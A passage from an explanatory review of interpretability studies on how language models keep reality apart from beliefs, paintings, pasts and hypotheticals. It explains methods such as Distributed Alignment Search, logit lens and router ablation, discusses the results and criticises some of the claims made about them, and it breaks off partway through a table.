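and because every vᵢ contains the same −r, the directions would point partly the same way even if the contexts had nothing in common. The researchers checked whether one particular phrase for reality was responsible. They repeated the analysis on Qwen with a fixed phrase, with varied phrases and with a bare statement such as "The cup is blue." A probe trained on one kind of context and applied to another scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.72 respectively. The sharing therefore doesn't depend on the words "in reality", although every version still compares the contexts with reality.

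They also asked whether the context and the object contribute separately to the vector. If they do, the vector for object E in context S should be close to a sum,

v(E, S) ≈ μ + e(E) + s(S),

where μ is the overall average, e(E) depends only on the object and s(S) only on the context. This formula accounted for 92 to 95 per cent of the variation in the three models. The parts for object and context were also close to perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.29 to 0.34. This is the same kind of sum that Feng and Steinhardt proposed for binding IDs, with a context in place of an identifier.

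A good fit means that little of the variation depends on particular combinations of object and context, but the context part could still be small. If objects differ from one another much more than contexts do, e(E) alone could account for most of the 92 to 95 per cent.

### Both colours reach the model's output

Steele and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the two colours reach the output. An independent researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. A model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector at every layer, as if that layer were the last.

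For each text, the researchers compared the scores of the two colours it mentioned with those of the two it didn't. In all three models, both mentioned colours rose well above the others in the late layers. Both are therefore still candidates at the output, and the answer depends on which scores higher.

Direct logit attribution traces a score back to individual attention heads. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score for a colour c is the product u_c · h, where h is the final vector and u_c a fixed vector for that colour word. Since h is the sum of everything the layers have added, the score splits into one term for each contribution:

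u_c · h = u_c · x₁ + u_c · x₂ + …

If x₁ is what one attention head added, u_c · x₁ is how much that head directly raised or lowered the score for c. Most of the effect came from a few heads in a narrow band of layers: 31 to 33 in Qwen, 16 to 20 in Pythia and 19 to 21 in Falcon3.

The researchers then listed the eight heads that contributed most to the real colour and the eight that contributed most to the painting's colour. The two lists shared no heads in any of the three models. Two random lists of eight from hundreds of heads would usually not overlap either, but these heads come from the same few layers and do similar jobs, so the lists should have matched if one group of heads wrote whichever colour was needed. The heads for the painting's colour also contributed more strongly than those for the real one.

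This method counts only what a head adds directly to the score, not what it passes to later layers. It can show where colours enter the output, but finding what decides between them required intervening on the model.

### Distributed Alignment Search

The simplest interchange intervention copies individual entries of a vector from one run to another. This works only if the model stores each piece of information in its own entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) for cases where pieces of information share entries.

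They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers. It then adds the hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, the result is −1.2 and the network correctly outputs "false".

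Suppose we try to change P to true by copying the first hidden number, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1). The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false", although P and Q should now both be true. The copy fails because each hidden number mixes P with Q. Rotating the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees separates P from Q, and copying the first rotated number then gives the right answer.

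In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it from examples. Let h be the vector in the target run and g the vector at the same place in the donor run. Let R be a matrix whose columns are the directions to be swapped, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The new vector is

h′ = h + RRᵀ(g − h).

g − h is the difference between the two runs. Multiplying it by Rᵀ measures that difference along each chosen direction, and multiplying by R turns the measurements back into a vector. h′ therefore matches the donor along the chosen directions and the target in every other direction.

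A case with two dimensions and one direction shows this. Let h = (1, 0), g = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8), written as a column. Then

1. g − h = (−1, 1).
2. Along R, this difference is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.
3. Adding 0.2 times R to h gives h′ = (1, 0) + (0.12, 0.16) = (1.12, 0.16).

The target's value along R was 0.6 and the donor's was 0.8. The value of h′ along R is 0.6 × 1.12 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.8, the same as the donor's. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), h and h′ both have the value −0.8.

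Steele and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted only R, over about 150 small steps. Each step made the model more likely to give the colour belonging to the donor's context after the swap. They then tested the finished subspace on new texts. They used texts with a single context each and kept the colour away from where the model answers, because earlier attempts had failed when the model could copy a colour from nearby words.

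The original method learned a full rotation of the vector, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The benchmark paper *RAVEL* (2024) describes a version that needs less because it learns only the directions to be swapped. DAS doesn't determine how many directions to swap, so researchers have to search for the right number by hand, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out. Steele and colleagues therefore tried 1 to 16 directions.

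### A few learned directions control the answer

The following table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34. The middle column is the proportion of new texts in which the swap led the model to answer with the painting's colour. The last column rescales this proportion using (x − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583), so that 0 is the random floor and 1 is full control.

| Subspace swapped | Answers with the painting's colour | Share of the range above the random floor |
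|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 | 0 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.583 | 0 |
| Learned, rank 1 | 0.883 | 0.72 |
| Learned, rank 2 | 0.967 | 0.92 |
| Learned, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 | 1 |

One learned direction gives most of the available control, and four give all of it. The two results of 0.583 are equal by coincidence. In three runs with different random choices and 200 new texts each, the direction between the averages scored 0.59 on average, and a random direction scored 0.56. A single learned direction averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, so the rank 1 result in the table is at the low end.

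In Pythia and Falcon3, one learned direction was enough to change every answer, compared with random baselines of 0.58 and 0.70. The researchers ran each test only once.

A subspace found with DAS can fail on new texts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of the method to look for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next in arithmetic. Even when the subspace was allowed to take up about half of the 4,096 available dimensions, swapping it produced the intended answer in only 1.6 per cent of new problems for one version of the model and 12.5 per cent for another. A rank-4 subspace that works every time is therefore a substantial result, although it can be hard to tell whether the model normally uses the subspace that DAS learns.

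### Why hand-built directions failed

The researchers built a direction by hand from the difference between the average vectors for the painting and for reality. They swapped the component along this direction, as in the table. They also steered the model with it, which did no better than steering with random directions of the same strength.

Steering changed 42 to 50 per cent of the answers in repeated runs, and this consistency could be mistaken for evidence of a real effect. Three random directions at the same layer gave results from 2 to 57 per cent, so steering would seem to work very well if compared with only the weakest and to do harm if compared with only the strongest. The researchers therefore compared it with a whole set of random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way as for the hand-built direction. On average, the random directions changed 40 per cent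 of the answers.

The direction separating two contexts does not control the choice between them because the average difference reflects how the vectors vary from text to text, while control depends on which changes the later layers respond to. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found an extreme case in questions about the number of days between two dates. On the Google model Gemma 2 2B, a probe could read the dates almost perfectly, but removing the directions it used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a rank-4 subspace found with a form of DAS at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42 per cent to zero.

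The angle between the probe's directions and the DAS subspace was about 88 degrees, which is what two random subspaces of that size would give. In the same study, a probe on Pythia-1.4b before any training, when the network cannot do the task at all, accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the dates. Information about the input can survive in a network that has not learned to use it, so a probe's success alone does not show that the network uses what the probe reads.

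Steering adds a direction at a fixed strength, which can also produce a vector that no real text would. Later layers may then respond in ways that reveal little about how they normally work. DAS reduces this risk by taking the new values from a real donor run, although combining parts of two runs can still produce an unusual vector.

### Why the random floor is so high

Swapping a random direction produced the painting's colour more than half the time, even though a random direction shouldn't carry information specific to paintings. Steele and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which a "full-magnitude" swap from a text about a painting transfers the painting's colour along any direction.

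It is still surprising that a random swap produces the painting's colour so often. In the formula for h′, a single random direction in a space of d dimensions carries on average only 1/d of the squared distance between the donor and the target, which is tiny when d is in the thousands. Either the swap must be stronger than the formula implies, or many of the texts must already have been close to giving that colour. In the same study's tests of transfer between contexts, random subspaces of rank 8 reached only 0.28 to 0.38. The floor for random swaps therefore depends more on the set-up than on the number of directions, and each result needs a floor measured in the same way.

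The floor is 0.583, so any subspace can add at most about 0.42. Only 30 of the 88 percentage points in a result of 0.883 come from learning the right direction.

### A colour or a choice of context?

An ideal demonstration would find one subspace that changes only the cup's real colour and another that changes only its colour in the painting. RAVEL sets a standard of this kind by testing whether an intervention changes one property without changing others. Steele and colleagues only partly met this standard. On Qwen and Falcon3, each subspace changed both colours, though it changed its target colour more. They attribute this to the same leakage and to the models not cleanly separating the two answers, even when the question names the context.

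The experiment counts a swap as successful if the model gives the colour that belongs to the donor's context. A subspace that selects the painting would pass this test, but so would one that only carries over the colour green. The second possibility is a greater concern for some models than for others because of the layers at which the researchers intervened.

| Model | Layers in total | Layers where heads write the colours | Layer of the swap |
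|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 31–33 | 34 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 32 | 16–20 | 19 |
| Falcon3-3B | 22 | 19–21 | 13 |

According to the paper, the swap takes place at or before the layers that write the colours to the output. That is true of Falcon3 and roughly true of Pythia, but on Qwen the swap is at layer 34, just after those layers. The researchers chose layer 34 because steering changed the most answers there. By that point the heads may already have fetched a colour into the vector, and the swap could replace that colour directly.

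Falcon3 is a better case because the swap comes six layers before the writing begins. But the donor's vector could still contain its colour as well as its context, because probes can read colours at the object's later mention. To separate the two, researchers need a donor whose colour differs from the one the target should give. The model will then answer with the donor's colour if the swap carries a colour, and with the colour its own text gives for the donor's context if the swap carries a choice of context.

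## Where is a character's belief separated from reality?

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues use donors of a different colour to test whether a swap carries a colour or a choice of context. They look only at belief and reality, and propose that the model uses two small subspaces at different places in the text. The value slot, at the colour word, holds the colour, whether it is Anna's belief or the truth. The router, at the last token of the question, selects which of the two colours the model gives.

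To look for these parts, the researchers needed models that can reliably tell a character's belief from reality, so they began by testing behaviour.

### Working out a belief from what someone saw

In the first task, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red. The text says that Carol saw one of them but not the other, and ends with "Carol thinks the cup is". If she saw only Anna, the right answer is blue. As in the CausalToM stories, the model has to infer the belief, but here both colours are painted on the same cup.

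The researchers randomised who painted the cup first to detect models that only repeat the last colour. They then compared accuracy when the painter Carol saw went last with accuracy when that painter went first, and called the difference the order gap. The last colour is also the cup's real colour, so a large gap could mean either that the model repeats the last colour or that it reports reality instead of Carol's belief. High accuracy with a small gap rules out both explanations.

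Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B had an accuracy of 0.87 but an order gap of 0.28. If both orders were equally common, its accuracy was almost 1 when the seen painter went last and about 0.73 when the seen painter went first. Pythia-2.8b's accuracy halved when the seen painter went first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in a way that order didn't explain. The main study used the same three models, but its texts state beliefs outright.

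Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors. The study shows the same architecture failing at 3B and succeeding at 7B only for Qwen, although Steele and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that this happened for all three. The other small models come from different families than the other large ones, so differences in training could explain part of the gap between small and large models.

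A larger sample shows a more gradual effect of size. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on 192 short stories. In one, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers computed

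log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word. A model that takes David's knowledge into account should have higher log odds when he was out. Only 14 of the 41 models showed this effect reliably. The best score was 74.5 per cent correct, compared with about 82.7 per cent for people and an average of 56.4 per cent for all the models.

A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Trott and colleagues also separately tested several larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, which scored between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent. These results show no jump to near-perfect performance at 7B. The stories in this study are longer than the painted-cup texts, and the model has to infer from David's absence what he knows. The boundary between 3B and 7B is therefore specific to short texts that state explicitly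 who saw whom.

Size doesn't help with every kind of belief question, either. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did better when a character's belief was false but worse when it was true. Trott and colleagues found that both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks for". The companion study's prompts use "thinks", so a model with a strong bias toward attributing false beliefs after that word could score well when Carol is mistaken, but it would do badly when she is right. The 7B models' small order gaps count against this bias as an explanation for their results.

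A model can also answer a question about a belief correctly without having a coherent account of the events. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), OLMo-2 13B could report where an item was and where one character believed it was, but could not accurately report that the same character had put the item in its first location.

### Examples in the prompt move the boundary

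The 3B models failed when the prompt contained no examples. With few-shot prompting, in which the prompt began with four solved cases, Qwen2.5-3B again scored 0.87 on the painted-cup task, but the order of the painters no longer made a difference. Its earlier failure therefore came partly from how the researchers asked the question.

Few-shot prompting had a different effect on the second task, where a stated belief conflicts with reality. The text contains the sentences "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is red", in random order, and ends with "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Without examples, base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, tended to give the colour mentioned last. Four examples raised the accuracy of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to about 0.95. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from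 the test, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the colour after a familiar phrase.

The same examples made Qwen2.5-3B worse at reporting the belief, because it picked up a strategy that depended on the order of the clauses. Steele and colleagues conclude that this model can infer a belief from what someone saw but can't keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality. The second claim is less well supported. On the first task, changing the prompt had turned an apparent inability into success, so failure with one set of examples is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

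The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions. The subspace that controls the colour was about as similar between the two models as it was between repeated runs on a single model. This suggests that instruction-tuning mainly made the model use an existing mechanism more readily. The companion study's swaps all use models with at least 7 billion parameters.

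### Stated and inferred beliefs share a subspace

An asserted belief states the colour, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". For a derived belief, the model has to infer the colour from what Anna saw. Steele and colleagues tested whether the model represents both kinds in the same place. They used DAS to learn one subspace that controls the answer about asserted beliefs and another for derived beliefs, then tried each subspace on the other kind. Transfer is again scaled so that 0 is the control a random subspace has and 1 is the control a learned subspace has over its own kind of belief. Here a random subspace changed no answers and each learned one changed every answer of its own kind, so a transfer of 0.74 means that the swap changed 74 per cent of the answers.

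On the base models, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.74 from asserted to derived beliefs and 0.79 in the other direction. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the derived subspace still controlled asserted beliefs well, at 0.89, but the asserted subspace reached only 0.47 on derived ones. The researchers suggest that instruction-tuning strengthens the part of the representation that is specific to working out a belief. But OLMo-2-7B-Instruct shows no such imbalance, so instruction-tuning alone can't explain the imbalance in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

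Each learned subspace had eight directions. Steele and colleagues compared the two subspaces using principal angles, which pair directions from the two, from best aligned to worst. The first three cosines were between 0.53 and 0.59, and the rest were below 0.1, about what random subspaces of this size would give. They call the three related directions a "shared core". Even the best-aligned pair is about 54 degrees apart, so the directions in the core are similar but not identical.

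Some sharing is unsurprising, because both kinds of text end in the same question, and the model has to arrive at a colour, such as "blue", before it outputs the answer. The experiment shows that the shared part is large enough for a subspace from one kind of text to control most answers in the other.

### Changing who saw the painting

To show that the model reaches the two kinds of belief differently, the researchers edited the text rather than the model's internal state. In the derived texts, they changed which painter the observer saw. For example, if Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, her belief should change from blue to red. The model's answer changed accordingly in 99 per cent of cases on Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5 per cent on Mistral-7B.

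When a text already states a character's belief, adding a sentence about who could see whom should not change the model's answer. In tests with 200 texts per model, the answer stayed the same in every case for both Qwen models and in 95 per cent of cases for Mistral-7B.

Any model that solves the painted-cup task has to change its answer when the observer sees the other painter, so the 99 per cent figure largely repeats the earlier behavioural result. The comparison with asserted beliefs adds that a sentence about visibility does not change the answer by itself, so the model is not simply reacting to any mention of seeing.

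Steele and colleagues describe the derived route as a lookback that depends on visibility, based on the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found in larger models. Steele and colleagues' own experiment shows that the answer depends on the visibility sentence, but they have not traced which attention heads in their models use it.

They also tested what happens when the two routes disagree, using GPT-4o-mini and 80 texts per condition. For example, a text might say that Anna believes the cup is blue and that someone then paints it red.

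- When Anna saw the painting, the model gave red as her belief in 91.2 per cent of cases.
- When she didn't see it, the model kept blue in 83.8 per cent.
- When she saw it but the text then restated that she believed the cup was blue, the model always answered blue.

The second result is hard to explain if the model only repeats the last colour, and the third shows that the model does not always put what Anna saw above what the text says she believes. But this is a behavioural test on a model whose internal state the researchers could not access, and they did not repeat it on an open model.

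### One slot for the believed and the real colour

The main experiments again use texts that state both a belief and a reality. If the model stores blue as "Anna's blue" and red as "the real red", a subspace that changes the answer about Anna should have little effect on the answer about the real cup. If the model stores both colours in a common format, the same subspace should change both answers.

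Suppose the donor's colour is green. After a swap in the subspace trained on belief, the model answers that Anna thinks the cup is green. When the researchers swap the same subspace for the question about reality, the model usually answers green again. Transfer between belief and reality, averaged over both directions, was 0.95 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 on Mistral-7B and 0.87 on OLMo-2-7B, compared with a random floor of about 0.03.

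Transfer stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at the five layers tested on Qwen2.5-7B, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.94 when the texts gave objects materials instead of colours. The slot is therefore not limited to colour words or to one carefully chosen layer.

The token at which the researchers made this swap is less clear. They call the result a "value-token subspace", which suggests the colour words in the two clauses, but their method description says the swap was made "at the answer token". A swap at the colour words would show that the model stores believed and real colours in a common format. But a swap at the end of the question might only replace the colour the model is about to give, which would change both answers however the model had stored them. The result a quarter of the way through the model makes the colour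 words more likely, because the answer usually reaches the last token only in later layers, as it did in the lookback experiments.

The result also depends on the DAS training objective. The researchers trained the subspace to change the answer to the donor's colour, and this objective doesn't reward including the context. A subspace trained this way could carry only the colour even if the model also recorded, elsewhere in the same vector, whose colour it was.

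### A perfect probe at the same token

The model does record the context at the colour words. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors at these words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether each came from the belief clause or the reality clause. In layers 1 to 28, the probe was right every time on held-out texts, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance.

This is compatible with a slot that has no context marker, because the probe can use any of the vector's thousands of directions, whereas the slot consists of only a few. For example, if a vector had two numbers, the first for the colour and the second for the context, a probe could read the context perfectly from the second number, and copying the first from a donor would change only the colour. The researchers claim that the directions that control the colour are separate from those that distinguish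 belief from reality.

A perfect score from the first layer may also have a simple cause. In "Anna believes the cup is blue", attention can immediately carry information about "believes" to "blue". The probe may be detecting a trace of "believes" that the model never uses.

The context information at the colour word could still be essential. When the question is about Anna, the model has to retrieve the colour from the belief clause and ignore the one in the reality clause, so something in the belief clause has to match what the model is searching for. In a lookback, the router would act as the pointer and the context information beside the colour as the address. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to such a pointer, but they did not test how attention uses it, or whether removing the context information at the colour words makes the model confuse the two answers. Their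 title says that the separation "lives in routing", but routing may depend on a context marker stored with each colour.

### A donor of another colour

To find the router, the researchers made swaps at the last token of the question. The donor text was about a different object with a different colour, so each possible explanation predicted a different answer. The following table shows one case in each direction. In both, Anna believes that the cup is blue, but it is red.

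| | Testing the belief router | Testing the reality router |
|---|---|---|
| Donor text | Ben believes the hat is green | The hat is really brown |
| Question about the cup | "The cup is" | "Anna thinks the cup is" |
| Answer without a swap | red | blue |
| Answer if the swap carries a colour | green | brown |
| Answer if the swap carries a choice of context | blue | red |
| Observed answer | blue | red |

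The prompt "The cup is" doesn't mention a context, and the models usually complete it with the real colour. After the swap, they gave the believed colour from their own text, not the donor's, in all 90 test cases. The reverse swap worked equally well, and these results held on every model. The new answer had a probability of about 0.99, while the donor's colour stayed below 0.08.

Steele and colleagues then used each router for the other's job, and each had little effect. If belief and reality were two settings of one switch, a subspace that could set the switch to "belief" should also be able to set it to "reality". The last column of the next table gives the larger of the two swapped effects as a share of what the correct router achieves, after subtracting the random floor.

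| Model | Accuracy on belief / reality without a swap | Value slot: transfer between belief and reality | Effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, the researchers decided that an effect below 0.30 would count as separation, and every model meets that standard. In one passage they give slightly higher maximum values, 0.20 for the main models and 0.28 for the additional Qwen ones, which are still below 0.30. The two routers are also close to perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.19 to 0.28 between their best-aligned directions. The angle is weaker evidence than the wrong-router test, because DAS can find different subspaces that do the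 same job, and the wrong-router test checks directly whether these two routers do.

In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the belief router had more effect on the switch to reality than the reality router had on the switch to belief. Steele and colleagues link this imbalance to the models' tendency to treat reality as the default when a question names no context. But Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same default without the imbalance, so the two need not be related.

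The router also doesn't depend on one verb. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model given this test, a router trained on texts with "believes" worked on texts with "reckons" and "is convinced", and the donor's colour appeared in at most 1.4 per cent of cases.

The main study includes a similar control for paintings, which reduces the doubt about whether its late swap in Qwen2.5-3B replaced a colour the model had already fetched. When Steele and colleagues used a donor painting with a different colour, Qwen2.5-3B and its 7B and 14B versions switched to the colour that their own text gave the painting. The donor's colour appeared at a rate of at most 0.13, so the swap mainly transferred a choice of context. They report this control only for Qwen, so the same doubt remains about Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

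### Removing the router

To check whether a model normally uses its routers, Steele and colleagues let it answer as usual and removed only the router from the vector. If h is the vector and R holds the router's directions, the new vector is

h′ = h − RRᵀh,

which sets the value along each of the router's directions to zero and leaves every other direction as it was. No donor is involved, so this change can't bring in information from another text.

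On OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 0.956 to 0.000, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on questions about the real cup from 1.000 to 0.022. Removing the router for the other type of question, or eight random directions, changed accuracy by less than 0.01. When the matching router was removed, the models mostly answered with the colour from the other context, so they could still retrieve a colour from the text but no longer selected the right one.

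Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with belief accuracy falling from 0.60 to 0.00 and reality accuracy from 0.77 to 0.02. These results are weaker evidence because the model already got many of the questions wrong. The researchers report this test only for these two models, so the evidence that models rely on their routers in normal use is narrower than the evidence from swaps.

A separate study found that Pythia-1B relies on different attention heads for what a person believes and for what is true. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. One experiment tested the model on texts in which a person has a false belief, such as that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Switching off one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the fact stayed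 at 0.71. Switching off three heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief to 1.00.

Here too, different parts of a model support the two answers. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model learned the fact in training, whereas Steele and colleagues' texts state that the cup is red. Wang and colleagues also studied whole attention heads, so these may not correspond to the routers at the end of a question.

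### The checks that the routers and models failed

If the router works like a switch, setting it to "belief" when the question is already about a belief should change nothing. Steele and colleagues tested this by copying the router from a belief donor into a question about Anna's belief. On the Qwen models, the swap disrupted some correct answers. On Mistral-7B, 66.7 per cent of answers survived, compared with 63.3 per cent after a random swap, so the test could not distinguish the effect of swapping the router from that of general disturbance.

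The researchers attribute the failure on Qwen to the donor texts, which they say produce a vector slightly unlike any the model would normally have at that point in such a question. That would make it a fault in the technique, and the ablation, which uses no donor, supports this explanation. But the failure also means that the copied subspace contains something besides the choice of context. On Qwen2.5-7B, only three of five runs met a stricter standard that included this check.

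Before intervening, the researchers required a minimum accuracy on both the belief and the reality question, since a swap is hard to interpret if the model was already answering wrongly. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each met this requirement on only one of five samples of texts. Their results for the value slot come from a sample that passed, which makes these models look more dependable than they are. Their transfer was steadier, between 0.81 and 0.92 in all five samples. Qwen2.5-14B passed on every sample, with transfer between 0.89 and 0.96, so the researchers treat it as their main Qwen model.

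## Do pictures, beliefs, pasts and hypotheticals share one mechanism?

The belief experiments compare only one kind of context with reality, so they can't show whether a model uses the same mechanism when the other colour comes from a painting, the past or a hypothetical. In their main study, Steele and colleagues tested this by learning a subspace on one kind of context and applying it to another.

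### Learning on one builder and testing on another

Suppose DAS learns a subspace from hypothetical texts such as "If things were different, the flower would be white", and swapping this subspace changes the colour the model gives. The researchers then apply the same subspace, unchanged, to other texts, such as one where Alice believes the flower is green or one where the flower was blue yesterday. The subspace should work about as well on beliefs as on hypotheticals if the model handles the two together, but little better than random directions if it handles them separately.

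Linguists had already used this kind of test on grammar. In "What did the cook burn?", "what" stands for the thing burned but comes at the start of the sentence. "It was the toast that the cook burned" also puts the burned thing before the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) took a mechanism learned on one such construction, inserted it into others and found that it generalised strongly across a range of them. The study also examined whether transfer is greater when two constructions share words. This matters for the texts about cups and flowers because they use the same objects and the same four colours in every context.

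Because random swaps also change some answers, Steele and colleagues rescale the success rate:

transfer index = (cross − floor) / (within − floor).

Here "cross" is how often the subspace changes the answer on a new builder, "within" is how often it does so on the builder it was trained on, and "floor" is how often a random subspace of the same size does so. Suppose a subspace learned from hypotheticals changes the answer in 83 per cent of belief texts and in all hypothetical texts, while a random subspace changes 37 per cent. The index is then

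(0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.46 / 0.63 = 0.73.

A value of 0 means the learned subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well on the new builder as on the one it was learned from.

### Transfer is high but incomplete

The following table gives the results for eight-direction subspaces. Every subspace changed all the answers for its own builder, so "within" is 1 throughout.

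| Model | Share of answers changed on other builders | Transfer index | Range of the index over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.915–0.916 | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.792–0.843 | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as a unified mechanism, and that lower values well above random would count as partial sharing. All three models reached 0.7 on average, but Qwen and Falcon3 each fell below it in one of their three runs. In their online overview, the researchers write that every model family meets the threshold, which they call "pre-registered". The paper says only that the threshold was fixed in advance, a weaker claim because pre-registration normally means a dated public record. The paper also describes the transfer in Falcon3 more cautiously, as partial.

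No natural threshold separates one mechanism from several. An index of 0.7 means that changing the builder loses almost a third of the available control. The test covers five of the main study's builders: a belief, a painting, a hypothetical, a "possibly" and one about time. The index is an average over the 20 combinations of a training builder and a different test builder, and some combinations do worse than the average.

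A router loses much less accuracy when only the wording changes than when the builder changes. The researchers trained a router on one standard sentence about a painting and tested it on versions with "shows", "depicts" and "according to". On Qwen2.5-3B, it produced the painting's colour in at least 98 per cent of cases. So unfamiliar wording probably doesn't fully explain the loss between builders, and part of what DAS learns seems specific to the kind of context.

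The number of directions needed suggests the same thing. On Qwen and Pythia, one or two learned directions were enough to control nearly all answers about paintings, but transfer between builders needed about four. With four directions, the index was 0.79 on Qwen, 0.82 on Pythia and 0.71 on Falcon3, at most 0.06 below the values for eight directions. Using two directions instead of four lowered the index by 0.14 on Qwen and 0.22 on Pythia, but raised it to 0.75 on Falcon3. On Qwen and Pythia, then, a subspace just large enough to control one kind of context is too small to control the others well.

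A high index doesn't require identical subspaces either. The subspaces for asserted and derived beliefs were only partly aligned, yet each controlled most of the other's answers. The model chooses among only a few colours, so a swap that captures part of the relevant difference can be enough to change the answer.

### Similar directions do not predict good transfer

Falcon3 has the most similar directions but the lowest index. If transfer came from directions that point the same way, its index should be the highest. The overview by Steele and colleagues wrongly calls Falcon3 the family with the least sharing among its directions and presents this as matching its low transfer.

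The mismatch is less surprising given the steering results, where the difference between two average vectors did not reliably control the answer. The researchers also tried steering one kind of context with the average difference from another. This improved on a random direction by only 0.07, compared with 0.39 for the context's own difference and 0.15 for the main direction common to all contexts. These figures are weak evidence that each context has its own code, because each comparison used a single random direction and the researchers had found that results for such directions vary widely. They therefore rely on the learned subspaces instead.

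The attention heads are another reason for caution. For each context, Steele and colleagues looked for the heads that write its colour to the output. The heads for different contexts lie in the same band of layers but overlap only partly, and the overlap differs from model to model. So even if one mechanism selects the context, several sets of heads seem to carry out the selection.

### Past to future, and the odd case of paintings

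After the main test, the researchers added a builder about the future. A subspace learned from texts about the past produced the future colour in 81 per cent of cases on Qwen, 90 per cent on Pythia and 83 per cent on Falcon3, compared with 27 to 33 per cent for random subspaces. These are raw rates from one run per model. If the subspaces again had full control over their own builder, the rates correspond to an index of about 0.73 on Qwen, 0.86 on Pythia and 0.76 on Falcon3.

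The overview presents this result as showing that the mechanism extends to a builder "never trained on at all", but that is true of every result in the transfer test, since each subspace is trained on only one builder. On Qwen and Pythia, transfer between past and future is about the same as the average for unrelated builders, even though past and future are closely related and might be expected to transfer clearly better than, say, a belief and a painting.

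Paintings are the main exception in the other direction. On all three models, subspaces learned from paintings worked less well on other builders than subspaces learned from the other contexts did. A subspace can control paintings partly through something peculiar to them, which doesn't help control beliefs. Painting is the only fictional builder in the causal test, so the result could reflect fiction in general, pictures in particular or the phrase "in the painting". Repeating the test with the dream and the movie, which the study includes elsewhere, would help separate these explanations.

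Painting is the weakest source among the contexts, but the rank results, the comparison with hand-built directions and the main study's colour-mismatch control all use paintings. We can't assume these results hold equally for a past or a hypothetical.

### Colours that are stated and colours that are inferred

The texts so far have stated each colour outright. In the companion study, a subspace learned from asserted beliefs also controlled derived ones, which suggested that the model puts both in the same slot. Steele and colleagues asked whether stated and derived colours also share a slot in hypotheticals and paintings.

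In these contexts, a derived colour depends on which of several conditions applies. For example, a text might say that the cup would be blue if it rained and red if it didn't, and then that it rained. For paintings, the model must work out which of several depicted sources is relevant. The researchers trained one subspace on asserted colours and another on derived colours, then tested each on the other kind of colour. They used Qwen2.5-14B and made the swap at the value token, so the experiment tests the value slot, not the router.

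| Context | Asserted to derived | Derived to asserted |
|---|---|---|
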